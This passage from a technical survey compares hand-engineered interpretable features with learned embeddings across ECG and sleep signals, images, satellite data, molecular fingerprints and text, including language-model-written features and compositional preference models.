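The hand-engineered features came closest to matching learned ones on the target that no cardiologist can read from an ECG, probably because the two studies used very different features. Strodthoff and colleagues summarised each lead with general statistics of a wavelet decomposition, which splits a signal into components at different time scales. These statistics don't directly record whether a P wave is present or how regular the beats are. Hughes and colleagues gave a random forest 555 measurements that the ECG machine had already made of specific waves and intervals.

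This changes the prediction about well-understood targets. Cardiologists had named and measured the parts of the ECG where a weak heart causes changes. The random forest could find the relevant combinations of these measurements from 40,994 examples, so nobody had to know in advance what the changes were.

The random forest is still a black box, even though its inputs are readable. Hughes and colleagues also tried a logistic regression on just five measurements, which a doctor could check by hand, and its AUROC was 0.86. Replacing the raw trace with named measurements lowered the AUROC by about 0.02, and moving from the random forest to the logistic regression lowered it by another 0.06. The simpler models transferred better to two outside sites. This is more direct evidence for simple models under distribution shift than the Parkinson's result in EEG-Bench.

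For brain and heart signals, the quality of the features matters at least as much as the type of target. Both weak baselines, the power spectrum for sleep and the wavelet statistics for ECGs, lacked measurements that specialists rely on.

### Label noise as a shared ceiling

Features and networks may also tie because of errors in the labels. Human sleep scorers agree with each other on 83% of epochs overall, but on only 63% for N1 and 67% for N3. A scorer who reads the same recording twice gives the same label only about 90% of the time. The best models in the 2022 comparison matched the human labels on 86% to 87% of epochs in two of the datasets, which is more than two scorers usually agree on. Part of any further gain may come from learning the habits of one dataset's scorers.

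As a simplified example, suppose there are only two sleep stages and each scorer makes random, independent errors. If two scorers agree on 83% of epochs, each mislabels about 9%. A perfect model would then score only 91%, and a true gap of 10 percentage points between two models would appear as a gap of about 8. Random noise of this size makes models look more alike, but it can't turn a large difference into a tie. The similarity in accuracy between features and networks on sleep is therefore mostly real, though a one-point lead for either means very little.

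The ejection-fraction labels come from ultrasound, so disagreement between cardiologists reading the ECG does not limit the score. But ultrasound readings of the same heart can differ by several percentage points, and patients close to the cut-off are the most likely to be mislabeled as a result. These errors lower the scores of both the random forest and the network.

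## Do hand-engineered features match learned ones on images and molecules?

Hand-engineered features are much less accurate than learned ones on everyday photographs, but mostly match them on molecules. Results on microscope, heart and satellite images fall in between. On brain and heart signals, hand-engineered features did well when they measured what specialists measure. Chemists have long described molecules by their parts, but there is no such list of measurements for everyday photographs, because people recognise a cat without knowing how they do it.

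### Two classic image features

A histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) describes the edges in each part of a picture. At every pixel, the method computes Gx, the brightness of the right neighbour minus that of the left, and Gy, the brightness of the pixel below minus that of the pixel above. If Gx is 30 and Gy is 40, the brightness changes with a strength of √(30² + 40²) = 50 in a direction of 53°. The method then splits the picture into small square cells, each with nine 20° bins. This pixel adds 50 to its cell's bin for 40–60°. The standard version finally divides the histograms of neighbouring cells by their combined size, so doubling the picture's contrast doesn't change the features.

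A local binary pattern (LBP) describes fine texture. It compares a pixel with its neighbours and writes 1 for each neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for each darker one. Suppose the centre is 90 and the eight neighbours, in order around the circle, are 120, 95, 80, 60, 70, 85, 100 and 130. The comparisons give 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. Multiplying these by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 and adding the results gives the code 195. The four bright neighbours sit side by side, which suggests that an edge passes through the pixel. The feature is a histogram of the pixels' codes.

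### Clothes and everyday photographs

Sen, Maiti and colleagues (*Feature Engineering is Not Dead*, 2025) combined HOG and LBP with measures of how irregular pixel values are along rows, columns and diagonals, and how similar adjacent rows and columns are. They trained a support vector machine on these features for several image collections, including Fashion-MNIST (70,000 small grey pictures of clothes in ten classes) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The table compares the classifier's accuracy with that of other methods they report.

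| Input | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, support vector machine | 89.7% | 57.8% |
| Hand-engineered features, support vector machine | 91.23% | 64.81% |
| Convolutional networks | 93–94% | 92.43% |

Raw pixels already do well on Fashion-MNIST, and the hand-engineered features improve on them by only 1.5 percentage points. Every garment is centred and shown at a similar scale, so a given pixel carries much the same information in every picture. In CIFAR-10, the animals and vehicles vary in position, pose, lighting and background, and the gap between the hand-engineered features and the network grows to almost 28 points.

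Part of that gap comes from the network's extra training. The network, MobileNetV2, was trained on more than a million labelled photographs from ImageNet before Sen and colleagues fine-tuned all of it on CIFAR-10. A fairer comparison is an older result they cite, in which Adam Coates and colleagues learned a single layer of filters by clustering and reached 79.6%. Even this simple method beat the designed features by about 15 points, although it also produced three times as many features.

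Better designed features could probably recover a few points, but accuracy would still be well short of 92%. The HOG cells for CIFAR-10 were eight pixels wide, compared with four for Fashion-MNIST, so they recorded edges more coarsely. Tramèr and Boneh's wavelet features scored about two points higher with only a linear model, despite private training. The support vector machine was less accurate and still too complex for a person to follow, because it used a curved decision boundary in a space of 1,281 features.

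### Tissue and heart scans

Medical images should suit designed features better, since each shows one organ and doctors know much of what to look for. In *Computational Mapping of Reactive Stroma in Prostate Cancer Yields Interpretable, Prognostic Biomarkers*, Pleasure, Redekop and colleagues (2026) tested this on the connective tissue around prostate tumours, which can change in response to the cancer. They cut microscope slides into small patches and kept only those without gland or tumour cells. They labelled patches from inside the tumour area as positive and those at least 10 mm from any tumour as negative.

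The hand-engineered features described the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei, and the amount, alignment and length of collagen fibres. The researchers trained several classifiers on them, including boosted trees and a small neural network, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.728. A small neural network trained on the frozen embedding from UNI, a foundation model for tissue images, reached 0.85 on the same split of patients. Because the researchers tried a small neural network on both representations, the difference probably comes mostly from the representation.

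On average, the nuclear and collagen features differed between patches the network classified as positive and negative, with larger nuclei, more collagen and less aligned fibres in the positive ones. These differences were too small to classify single patches well. Pathologists also had trouble with the task. On 100 patches, the best of four was right 59% of the time, compared with 70% for the network. This task therefore fits the earlier prediction that learned features do best where nobody can say exactly what to look for.

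Two details complicate this comparison. The hand-engineered features depended on neural networks, one to outline the nuclei and another to generate an artificial collagen image from the ordinary stained slide, and any errors these networks made would have weakened the features. Positive patches also came from patients with more serious cancers than negative patches did, so the embedding may have picked up differences between patients that are unrelated to the tissue's response. An AUROC of 0.80 on slides from other institutions makes it less likely that this explains the whole gap. On needle biopsies, however, the network behind the embedding scored only 0.49 until Pleasure and colleagues retrained it with biopsy images.

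The gap is much smaller in two studies of heart scans reviewed in *Quantitative imaging analysis in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* (Pradeep Kundur, Rai and colleagues, 2026). Both used radiomics, which applies hundreds of formulas for shape and texture to a region of a scan, here the heart muscle. One study tried to distinguish an inherited thickening of the heart from thickening due to high blood pressure. Radiomics had an AUROC of 0.80 and a convolutional network had 0.83, with almost completely overlapping confidence intervals. The other study, with 759 patients, tried to detect scars without injecting a contrast agent, and radiomics had 0.78 to deep learning's 0.77. The review says that deep learning frequently discriminates better, but these two direct comparisons don't show that. In both, a person or program first had to outline the heart muscle, which removes much of the variation in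 position and background that makes photographs hard to classify.

### Tree species from space

The Dutch forest inventory sends people to record the trees on sample plots. Ishikawa, Bonannella and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Deep Embeddings for Tree Species Classification*, tried to predict the dominant species on these plots from a year of satellite measurements. Their hand-engineered features came from 19 measurements, such as radar reflection, infrared brightness and an index of greenness. For each, they took the median in every season and fitted a yearly wave to the monthly values:

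P(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂ cos(2πt) + β₃ sin(2πt),

where t is time in years. The wave's amplitude, √(β₂² + β₃²), is easy to interpret. For greenness, it is large for an oak, which loses its leaves, and small for a pine. With the wave's other parameters and its fitting error, this gives 209 features per plot.

The researchers trained the same kind of 500-tree random forest on these features and on embeddings from three pretrained networks. The table gives accuracy on about 1,500 plots, with species sorted into 7 or 13 classes.

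| Features | 7 classes | 13 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal and wave features | 69.5% | 62.8% |
| Presto, frozen | 69.4% | 60.7% |
| AlphaEarth, frozen | 72.1% | 62.6% |
| TESSERA, frozen | 73.0% | 65.4% |
| Presto, fine-tuned | 78.6% | 70.3% |

Frozen Presto roughly tied with the hand-engineered features on seven classes and did slightly worse on 13. Fine-tuning put it about nine points ahead on seven classes and seven points ahead on 13. The small leads of the other two frozen networks are less certain. In a separate comparison of satellite sensors, Ishikawa and colleagues report 74.2% for the same hand-engineered features on seven classes. That score would put the features ahead of all three frozen embeddings but behind fine-tuned Presto.

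Two networks trained without pretraining on only about 830 plots reached a little over 73% on seven classes. The designed features didn't outperform them, which is surprising with so few examples. A likely reason is that a single yearly wave has to rise and fall at the same pace, so it can't represent a sudden greening in spring. The fine-tuned network responded most to changes in March and April, in September and, for several species, in November, when species differ in how they gain and lose their leaves.

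A larger dataset shows a danger of fine-tuning. It has 13,790 points, but experts added most of them by marking areas around known plots on satellite images, so many points are near-copies of their neighbours. With a random split, fine-tuned Presto scored 94.5% and the hand-engineered features 84.5%. When the researchers kept each marked area entirely in either the training or the test data, every method's score fell to between 45% and 62%, and the frozen AlphaEarth and TESSERA embeddings scored highest.

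They also used these models to map a sample of a million forest pixels. The fine-tuned model labelled only 0.5% of the forest as pine, compared with 30.7% in the inventory. The hand-engineered features gave 15.4%, which is also far too low, but the resulting map was at least recognisable. Features that don't change during training can't overfit to particular plots, though the random forest trained on them still can.

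### How a molecular fingerprint works

The standard hand-engineered representation for molecules is the extended-connectivity fingerprint (ECFP), which lists the small fragments in a molecule. For ethanol, CH₃–CH₂–OH, these include CH₃, CH₂ and OH.

1. Every atom except hydrogen gets a starting number. A hash function, which is a fixed formula that turns any input into a random-looking integer, computes it from the atom's element, charge, attached hydrogens and number of other neighbours, among other properties. Ethanol has three such atoms, and each gets a different number.
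2. Every atom then gets a new number, which the hash function computes from its old number, its neighbours' numbers and the types of bond between them. The new number stands for a fragment: the atom with its immediate neighbours. This gives ethanol three more numbers.
3. Each repetition widens the fragments by one bond in every direction. The common version, ECFP4, stops after two rounds. In ethanol, all three second-round fragments cover the whole molecule, which the central carbon's first-round fragment already covered, so the method discards them. Six numbers remain.
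4. To get a list of fixed length, such as 2,048 positions, the method divides each number by 2,048 and uses the remainder as a position. The binary version puts a 1 there, and the count version records how many times the fragment occurs.

Dimethyl ether, CH₃–O–CH₃, contains the same atoms as ethanol but shares only one of the six numbers in ethanol's fingerprint, the starting number for CH₃. The fingerprint therefore distinguishes the two molecules. It also doesn't depend on the order in which someone lists the atoms.

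### Twenty-four networks against one fingerprint

*Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning* (Praski, Adamczyk and Czech, 2025) compared 28 representations on 25 datasets. Pretrained neural networks produced 24 of the representations, and the other four were hand-engineered, including the count version of ECFP. The tasks were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a molecule is toxic. The test molecules had different core structures from the training molecules, which makes the tasks harder and closer to real drug discovery. All networks stayed frozen, and every representation was tested with the same three simple classifiers.

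To combine the results, the researchers used a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model, which works somewhat like a chess rating. Each representation i has an ability βᵢ, and the probability that i beats j on a dataset is

1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

If two AUROC scores differ by 0.01 or less, each representation gets a win. The Bayesian model uses the wins to calculate a range of plausible abilities for each representation, instead of one best guess. Two representations count as practically equivalent if there is at least a 95% probability that the chance of one beating the other lies between 35% and 65%. Otherwise, one counts as better if there is at least a 95% probability that it wins more than half the time.

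By this test, one network, CheMeleon, was better than ECFP, seven were practically equivalent to ECFP, and 16 were worse. Mean AUROC was 0.812 for CheMeleon, 0.800 for ECFP and 0.721 for the weakest network. ECFP also required much less compute, processing 10,000 molecules in under a second without a graphics processor, while CheMeleon needed about ten seconds with one.

CheMeleon's lead over ECFP is narrow. It won on 12 datasets, tied on 11 and lost on two. Counting each tie as a win for both gives CheMeleon 23 wins to ECFP's 13, or 64% of the total. The result was inconclusive under a stricter version of the test, which requires an average win probability above 70%. The main test can also overstate certainty, because it treats all the wins on one dataset as independent evidence.

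Praski and colleagues then compared CheMeleon and ECFP on 11 datasets from outside the usual benchmarks, this time measuring the size of the difference as well as which scored higher. CheMeleon averaged 0.821 and ECFP 0.810. They estimated CheMeleon's advantage on a new dataset at about 0.007, less than the 0.01 they had set as the smallest difference worth caring about. They put the probability of practical equivalence at about 67% and of a useful advantage for CheMeleon at about 32%, so the comparison found no definite advantage. A useful advantage for ECFP was very unlikely, so CheMeleon is a reasonable choice when the extra computing power is available.

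The four networks with a better average rank than ECFP had all learned to predict hand-engineered descriptors. CheMeleon, for example, learned to predict Mordred descriptors, a large set of quantities that describe a molecule's structure and physical properties. Networks that learned only by filling in hidden atoms or by comparing altered copies of molecules mostly did worse.

*On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints* (Money-Kyrle, Dablander and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict a molecule's ECFP. With boosted trees as the predictor, the network's embedding beat fixed fingerprints on five of six drug-related tasks. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the network takes the molecule as input, not the fingerprint. Pretraining explains only part of the result, since the pretrained network outperformed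 the same network with random weights on just three of the six tasks. The better representation also depended on the predictor. For two other properties, including how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, a version of ECFP won with boosted trees, while the embedding won with kernel ridge regression, a smoother kind of model.

### Is a hashed fingerprint interpretable?

ECFP is hand-engineered in that people designed the whole procedure, though they didn't choose the individual fragments. A weight on position 904 is hardly more informative than a weight on coordinate 317 of an embedding. Software can trace the position back to particular atoms in a given molecule, which is more than an embedding allows, but unrelated fragments can share a position. For example, fragments numbered 5,000 and 9,096 are both assigned to position 904, because both numbers leave a remainder of 904 when divided by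 2,048. A 1 in that position could therefore mean either fragment or both.

Some fingerprints are more readable than ECFP because they check for patterns that chemists listed in advance, such as particular rings or functional groups. Mordred descriptors are closer to how chemists usually describe molecules, although the set is large and some of its entries are obscure. In the benchmark by Praski and colleagues, Mordred had a mean AUROC of 0.802 and was practically equivalent to ECFP, so choosing more readable features did not clearly reduce accuracy.

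Sort & Slice keeps ECFP's fragments but drops the last step. It gives each of the most common fragments in the training data its own position, so no two fragments share one, which makes the fingerprint easier to interpret than the ordinary hashed version. In tests by Money-Kyrle and colleagues, boosted trees using Sort & Slice were more accurate than the pretrained network on two tasks where the network beat boosted trees using the hashed version.

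### Why photographs and molecules differ

Before a computer processes a molecule, chemists have already described it as named atoms and bonds. A fragment such as an OH group also tends to have similar effects in different molecules, for instance making them dissolve more easily in water. In a photograph, by contrast, an edge at 53° in one corner means little without the rest of the picture, and if a cat in the picture moves eight pixels to the left, its edges fall into different HOG cells.

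The designed and learned methods are also more alike for molecules than for images. A typical graph neural network updates each atom's vector by combining it with those of its neighbours. ECFP does much the same, but with a fixed hash function instead of a learned formula. HOG resembles only the early layers of an image network, whose later layers combine edges into textures, parts and whole objects.

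Pretraining data probably matter too. ImageNet's labels include many of the same animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10's, while most molecular networks learned from structures without any measurements of what the molecules do in the body. But this can't be the whole explanation. The network CLAMP had learned from laboratory measurements of biological activity, yet after Praski and colleagues retrained it without the molecules in their benchmark, it was still worse than ECFP.

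## Do interpretable features match embeddings on text, and can language models write them?

Linguists, like chemists, had named the parts of their subject long before computers processed it, and grammars and dictionaries describe many of the relations between words. But as with photographs, much of what a sentence means depends on knowledge that nobody has written down as rules. Interpretable features should therefore do best on tasks that depend mainly on grammar and word relations, and worse on broad judgements such as whether an argument is convincing. A newer approach that may help with those judgements is to have a language model (a network trained to predict the next word in large amounts of text) read each document and score it on features with plain names.

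### Tense and entailment

Cleveland and Bearman (2026), in *Classifying Dominant Temporal Orientation without Pretrained Text Embeddings*, classified sentences as mainly about the past, the present or the future. Verb tense alone doesn't settle this, since "We had better buy a car" has a past-tense verb but concerns the future. They described each sentence with 101 counts, covering 49 kinds of word, 45 grammatical relations and seven patterns that often signal the future. Boosted trees using these counts had an average accuracy of 91.1% in cross-validation, which repeats the test with a different part of the data held out each time. The trees scored about 10 points lower with frozen embeddings from Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, and about 12 points lower with those from Sentence-BERT.

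These are weak baselines. Both networks are general-purpose encoders designed to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, and "I went to Paris" differs from "I will go to Paris" mainly in tense. Fine-tuning would probably have made that difference easier to detect, but Cleveland and Bearman didn't fine-tune either network. Boosted trees also suit counts better than embeddings, because each split in a tree uses one number, while an embedding usually spreads information over many.

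The data may favour the counts too. Cleveland and Bearman labelled all 1,799 sentences together, following rules they had written, so nobody knows how often independent readers would agree with them. About 19% of the sentences come from templates such as "I will go to Paris next week", which they added after seeing their classifier's mistakes. Near-copies from a template can appear in both the training and the test data, which probably raises every model's score.

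Textual entailment is a harder test because strong networks already exist for it. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, as "A person is walking" follows from "A blonde woman is walking". *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo, 2026) compares the two sentences using 17 features. Many rely on ConceptNet, a database of relations such as "a woman is a person". One feature, for example, measures how well the words of the two sentences match, counting a more general word as a match, and multiplies the result by 0.01 if any pair of words conflicts.

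A logistic regression on the 17 features reached an accuracy of 0.828 on SICK, a collection of sentence pairs that people labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Without the neutral pairs, it reached 0.96, compared with 0.98 for RoBERTa, a network that earlier researchers had fine-tuned for the task. Coming within 0.02 of a fine-tuned network is much better evidence for interpretable features than beating two untuned encoders.

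The paper also compares the features with a fine-tuned BERT on all three classes, training both on a version of SICK in which another team had revised some labels. BERT led by 88.3% to 85.0% on pairs whose labels hadn't changed, but the features led by 50.8% to 29.4% on pairs whose labels had. Torres-Moreno and colleagues conclude that BERT overfits to the annotators' habits. That may be so, but only about 11% of the labels changed, judging from the features' overall accuracy of 81.3%. That would put BERT at about 82% overall, practically tied with the features.

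Nine of the 17 features aren't purely linguistic, because they summarise similarities between word embeddings. Removing them lowered accuracy from 0.828 to 0.796 on three classes and only from 0.958 to 0.955 on two. So the remaining features, based mainly on ConceptNet, account for most of the accuracy, especially in separating entailment from contradiction.

Named features also made mistakes easier to diagnose. Given a description of a woman "putting away an instrument", the model predicted with 99.5% confidence that she was "playing an instrument". Torres-Moreno and colleagues traced this error to ConceptNet, which links "playing" so closely to "instrument" that the features treated the two words as a match.

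### Ratings of code and products

Code readability depends on readers' judgment, so a grammar can't determine it. In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) used a linear model with 11 features to predict people's readability ratings of 1,100 pieces of code. Four features are simple measurements, such as the number of operators per line and the length of the longest line. Five use surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that a language model gives to the next piece of code. A name with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a name with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The last two describe how the parts of a program cluster or spread out in an embedding space.

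Wang and Barr measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the code in the same order as the human ratings and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. When they trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth, the features averaged 0.638. The best baseline, OpenAI's large language model GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 0.537. It rated the code directly, without seeing any human ratings first.

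That lead depends heavily on one dataset, which contains only 17 programs but counts as much towards the average as a dataset of 360. Without those 17 programs, the features average 0.59, GPT-6.1 Sol 0.49, and an older feature-based model by Posnett and colleagues 0.53. On each of the other five datasets, at least one baseline beat the 11 features, though not always the same one. Wang and Barr had also used all six datasets to choose the features, so the sixth dataset was never completely new.

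The study also provides little evidence about learned representations. The only baseline network trained on readability ratings averaged 0.284, and the main comparison has no modern code model fine-tuned on the ratings. The study does support the claim that a few measurements with fitted weights can follow human ratings more consistently than ratings generated by a much larger model.

Product reviews provide a cleaner comparison. In *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025) predicted the one-to-five-star ratings of Amazon reviews. One of their simpler models used TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a review and the fewer other reviews contain it. Each input corresponds to a word anyone can read, although there are thousands of them. The table compares logistic regression on these weights, logistic regression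 on Word2Vec embeddings, and a BERT network that its developers had already fine-tuned on product reviews. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Product category | TF-IDF | Word2Vec | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and accessories | 48.1% | 43.7% | 53.8% |
| Office products | 53.8% | 47.5% | 55.8% |
| Automotive | 49.9% | 42.5% | 55.1% |
| Video games | 50.2% | 45.1% | 53.5% |

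TF-IDF word weights scored four to seven points higher than the older embedding and two to six points lower than BERT. The true gap with BERT may be larger, because Atrey and colleagues removed common words and punctuation from the reviews, while BERT learned from whole sentences. Changing the predictor mattered less than changing the representation. A neural network on the same weights scored between 1.8 points lower and 1.4 points higher than logistic regression.

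### Choosing an algorithm from a written problem

Some texts describe problems with exact numbers, such as a list of parcels to pack into as few boxes as possible. Several algorithms can solve such a problem, and the best one varies from case to case. Experts usually predict the best algorithm from hand-engineered features of the problem. In *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025) instead gave the written problem to a frozen language model and used its hidden state, the vector in its last layer, as the input to a classifier.

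The study covered five language models and four kinds of problem. With boosted trees as the classifier, hidden states and expert features were about equally accurate. The only significant difference was on packing problems, where hidden states were about four points more accurate.

This tie is weak evidence that the two kinds of input are equally useful. Across the study, boosted trees were only about four points more accurate than always choosing the algorithm that won most often in the training data, and if neither kind of input helps much, the two can't differ by much. The expert features also take at most a few milliseconds to compute on an ordinary processor, so there is little practical reason to replace them where they exist.

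### How a language model can write features

Proposing a feature, such as "uses concrete examples", is a separate task from scoring how far each text fits it. A person can propose the features and have a language model score the texts. QA-Emb, a 2024 method, builds a vector from a language model's answers to a list of yes-or-no questions about a text. A language model can also do both tasks.

Language models tend to get worse as their input gets longer, so they may propose worse features if they are shown the whole dataset and asked what distinguishes the texts. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, split the task into small comparisons instead.

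1. **Comparison.** The language model reads two letters at a time. It writes down the features on which they differ and which letter is stronger on each, for example that the first applicant has more experience and the second writes more fluently.
2. **Grouping.** The same feature turns up in different words in different comparisons, so a second request to a language model groups the descriptions into a shared list. Each comparison then has one of three entries for each feature: the first letter was stronger, the second was stronger, or the language model didn't mention it.
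3. **Choice model.** A statistical model estimates a score for every letter on every feature. If Δ is the first letter's score minus the second's, the probability that the language model mentions feature k is σ(ln(e^Δ + e^−Δ) + γₖ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If it does mention the feature, the probability that it names the first letter as stronger is σ(Δ + β).
4. **Reliability filter.** For each feature, the method estimates how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences between the letters and how much is noise. It drops features that are too noisy, along with those whose scores the comparisons don't pin down, and fits the model again.

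The two extra constants in the third step correct for the language model's biases. γₖ is higher for features the model tends to mention whether or not they matter, and β is positive if the model tends to pick whichever letter comes first. Suppose γₖ is −2 and β is 0.2. If two letters have equal scores, the model mentions the feature 21% of the time and, when it does, picks the first letter 55% of the time. If the first letter scores two units higher, these figures rise to 50% and 90%. The lack of a mention is therefore also evidence that the two letters are similar in that respect.

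Arnaudo and colleagues tested the method on 200 artificial cover letters in which they had planted 16 relevant qualities, such as years of experience and knowledge of a programming language. The method found all 16, while GPT-5.4, given all the letters at once, found 13. The method's features were also more distinct. Of its 21 features, 16 corresponded to a single planted quality, compared with 13 of GPT-5.4's 21. The method cost $3.45 to run, and GPT-5.4 cost $0.26.

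Most of the improvement in finding qualities came from the comparisons, not the statistics. When a language model directly scored the 21 features that passed the filter, its scores still tracked 15 of the 16 qualities. The choice model mainly helped keep the features distinct.

### How accurate are model-written features?

Artificial letters can show whether a method finds planted features, but not whether the features it finds predict anything people care about. To test the latter, Arnaudo and colleagues used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark replies that changed their mind. The task was to pick the successful reply from a pair. The comparison and grouping steps produced 29 features from 300 exchanges, and 16 passed the filter. They include concrete illustrations, structured rebuttals and confrontational tone. A smaller language model then scored every exchange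 from 0 to 10 on each feature, and logistic regression used the scores to predict which reply succeeded.

The table gives accuracy on 800 held-out pairs, with 95% intervals. Guessing would score 50%.

| Input | Number of features | Accuracy | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered (Tan and colleagues, 2016) | 3,205 | 63.75% | 60.4–67.0% |
| Discovered, all | 29 | 62.63% | 59.4–66.0% |
| Discovered, after the filter | 16 | 62.13% | 58.9–65.5% |
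| Embedding | 3,072 | 61.63% | 58.3–65.0% |
| Proposed by a language model without data | 16 | 61.25% | 58.0–64.6% |
| Proposed by a language model from a sample | 42 | 59.88% | 56.5–63.3% |
| Length of the reply | 1 | 59.25% | 55.9–62.8% |

The 16 filtered features got 497 of the 800 pairs right and the embedding got 493, too small a difference to show that either is better. The hand-engineered features got 510. A sample of 800 pairs is too small to separate methods this close together, but overlapping intervals don't prove that two methods are equally good, especially when both are tested on the same pairs.

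Reply length alone closes more than half of the gap between guessing and the best score. The test therefore leaves little room for any representation to outperform the others, much as human disagreement does in sleep staging. It also gives only weak support for the discovery method, because a language model given only a short description of the task and no data proposed 16 features that scored less than a point below the filtered ones.

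The discovered features are easier to understand as a set. Many of the 3,205 hand-engineered features are word counts, which are easy to understand individually, but nobody can keep thousands of them in mind. The discovered set has sixteen named features, which do about as well and are few enough to discuss one by one. For example, replies with evidence and specific cases were more clearly associated with success than replies that relied on tone.

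Barlier and Skrlj (2026), in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, found larger differences when the language model used prediction errors to propose new features. Each row of their data combines a text with ordinary columns, such as a Kickstarter project's title with its funding goal and category. In each round, GPT-5.4 proposed about 90 features, each with a short list of possible values. A cheaper language model assigned the values to every row, and the researchers used boosted trees to measure how much each feature helped. GPT-5.4 then received pairs of rows that the trees had ranked in the wrong order and proposed features that might separate them. After 15 rounds, the trees used the ten most useful features.

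| Inputs (AUROC) | Kickstarter success | Helpful book review | Good programming question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary columns only | 0.744 | 0.761 | 0.854 |
| With TF-IDF | 0.753 | 0.825 | 0.947 |
| With an embedding | 0.757 | 0.820 | 0.951 |
| With ten model-written features | 0.764 | 0.837 | 0.932 |

The ten features were the best of the three text representations on two datasets and the worst on the third, where the texts are long and full of code. Barlier and Skrlj took the embedding from MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, and compressed it to 50 numbers, so a better embedding might have beaten the features on the first two datasets. They also chose the ten features from more than a thousand candidates by their measured effect on AUROC, and describe no separate data for the final test. Picking the best of so many candidates makes the result look better than it would on new data, and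 this alone could account for the 0.007 lead on Kickstarter. The 0.012 lead over TF-IDF on book reviews is somewhat safer.

### Predicting a model's success and a person's preference

Two uses of named features come from research on language models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict whether a language model would answer a particular question correctly. An average benchmark score doesn't help much with this, because it doesn't distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

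Researchers wrote 18 scales that describe what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding other people's beliefs. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with descriptions and examples for every level. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may be level 4 for understanding beliefs and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers trained a classifier on these ratings to predict when each of 15 language models succeeds.

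The ratings predicted success better than either an embedding of the question or a fine-tuned network, and the advantage was greatest on new tasks and benchmarks, where features with a stable meaning should help. A classifier that uses an embedding can learn that questions with a certain wording tend to be hard, but this may not hold in another benchmark. Questions that require four-step reasoning are more likely to be hard across benchmarks.

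However, part of the advantage may have little to do with abilities. The classifier also used measures of how unusual a question was, how much work it involved, and how easily someone could guess the answer. Zhou and colleagues expected these three measures to explain an important share of the successes, and a multiple-choice question is easier to get right by luck. *Scales++* (2025) later used 16 of the scales for a different purpose, having GPT-4o rate questions on them to choose a smaller set for cheaper testing.

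The other use is in training. Developers often train a preference model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, and then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. The preference model is usually a fine-tuned network that outputs one number. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) instead had a language model score each response on 13 named features, including factuality, readability and bias. They added response length on one dataset, where it helped. If r₁ and r₂ are the lists of scores for two responses, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is σ(λ · (r₁ − r₂)), where λ holds one weight per feature.

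To compare the two kinds of preference model, Go and colleagues generated 16 responses to each request and selected the one each model scored highest. Another language model, Claude 2, then compared that response with a randomly chosen one.

| Preference model | Wins, assistant dialogues | Wins, Stack Exchange-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Named features scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Named features scored by Flan-T5 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
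| Fine-tuned Flan-T5 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The second and third rows use the same network, so comparing them shows the effect of the named features most directly. The effect is large on the dialogues, but on the other dataset the difference is 1.6 points, well within the standard errors of about four points. The first row comes from a single run.

The judge of these wins was also a language model, Claude 2, rather than a person. Claude 2 may rate helpfulness and detail the way GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 do, which would favour the features those models scored. The stability tests don't depend on Claude 2. Go and colleagues trained two copies of each preference model on separate halves of the data, and the copies disagreed less about which responses to select when they used named features. The theory of estimation error predicts this, because a model with only 14 weights to learn has less room to fit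 noise.

### Is a feature interpretable if an opaque model scores it?

If people can check what a feature measures, it doesn't matter much that an opaque program computed it. Cleveland and Bearman used a trained program to count past-tense verbs, but anyone can recount them. A score of 7 for confrontational tone is harder to check, but people can rate a sample of the same replies and see whether they agree with the score. Zhou and colleagues compared their language model's ratings with human ones for this reason.

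Such checks are necessary because the scores can be wrong. When Da Ros and colleagues asked language models for features of a packing or scheduling problem, the models reliably copied numbers from the text but often failed to calculate an average. Some gave a wrong number instead of declining to answer. A score can also measure something other than what its name suggests. In one of the alternatives that Arnaudo and colleagues tested on cover letters, the features tracked 12 of the 16 planted qualities but had a suitable name for only 11.

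A language model's overall judgement of a text may also influence every score it gives. The 16 persuasion features that a language model proposed without data varied in only about four independent ways. This may be because good arguments tend to be clear, relevant and well organised all at once. But if the language model gave high scores to replies it judged good overall, the 16 names would make a single opaque judgement look like a detailed explanation.

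Surprisal has a different problem. It is defined exactly, but no one can tell from a variable name how many bits it should get, because the answer depends on the language model that computes it. Wang and Barr tried 15 combinations of language model and embedding model, and all 11 features kept the same direction of effect in every one. This is their best evidence that the features don't depend on the quirks of one network, though a programmer still can't verify a particular value by hand.

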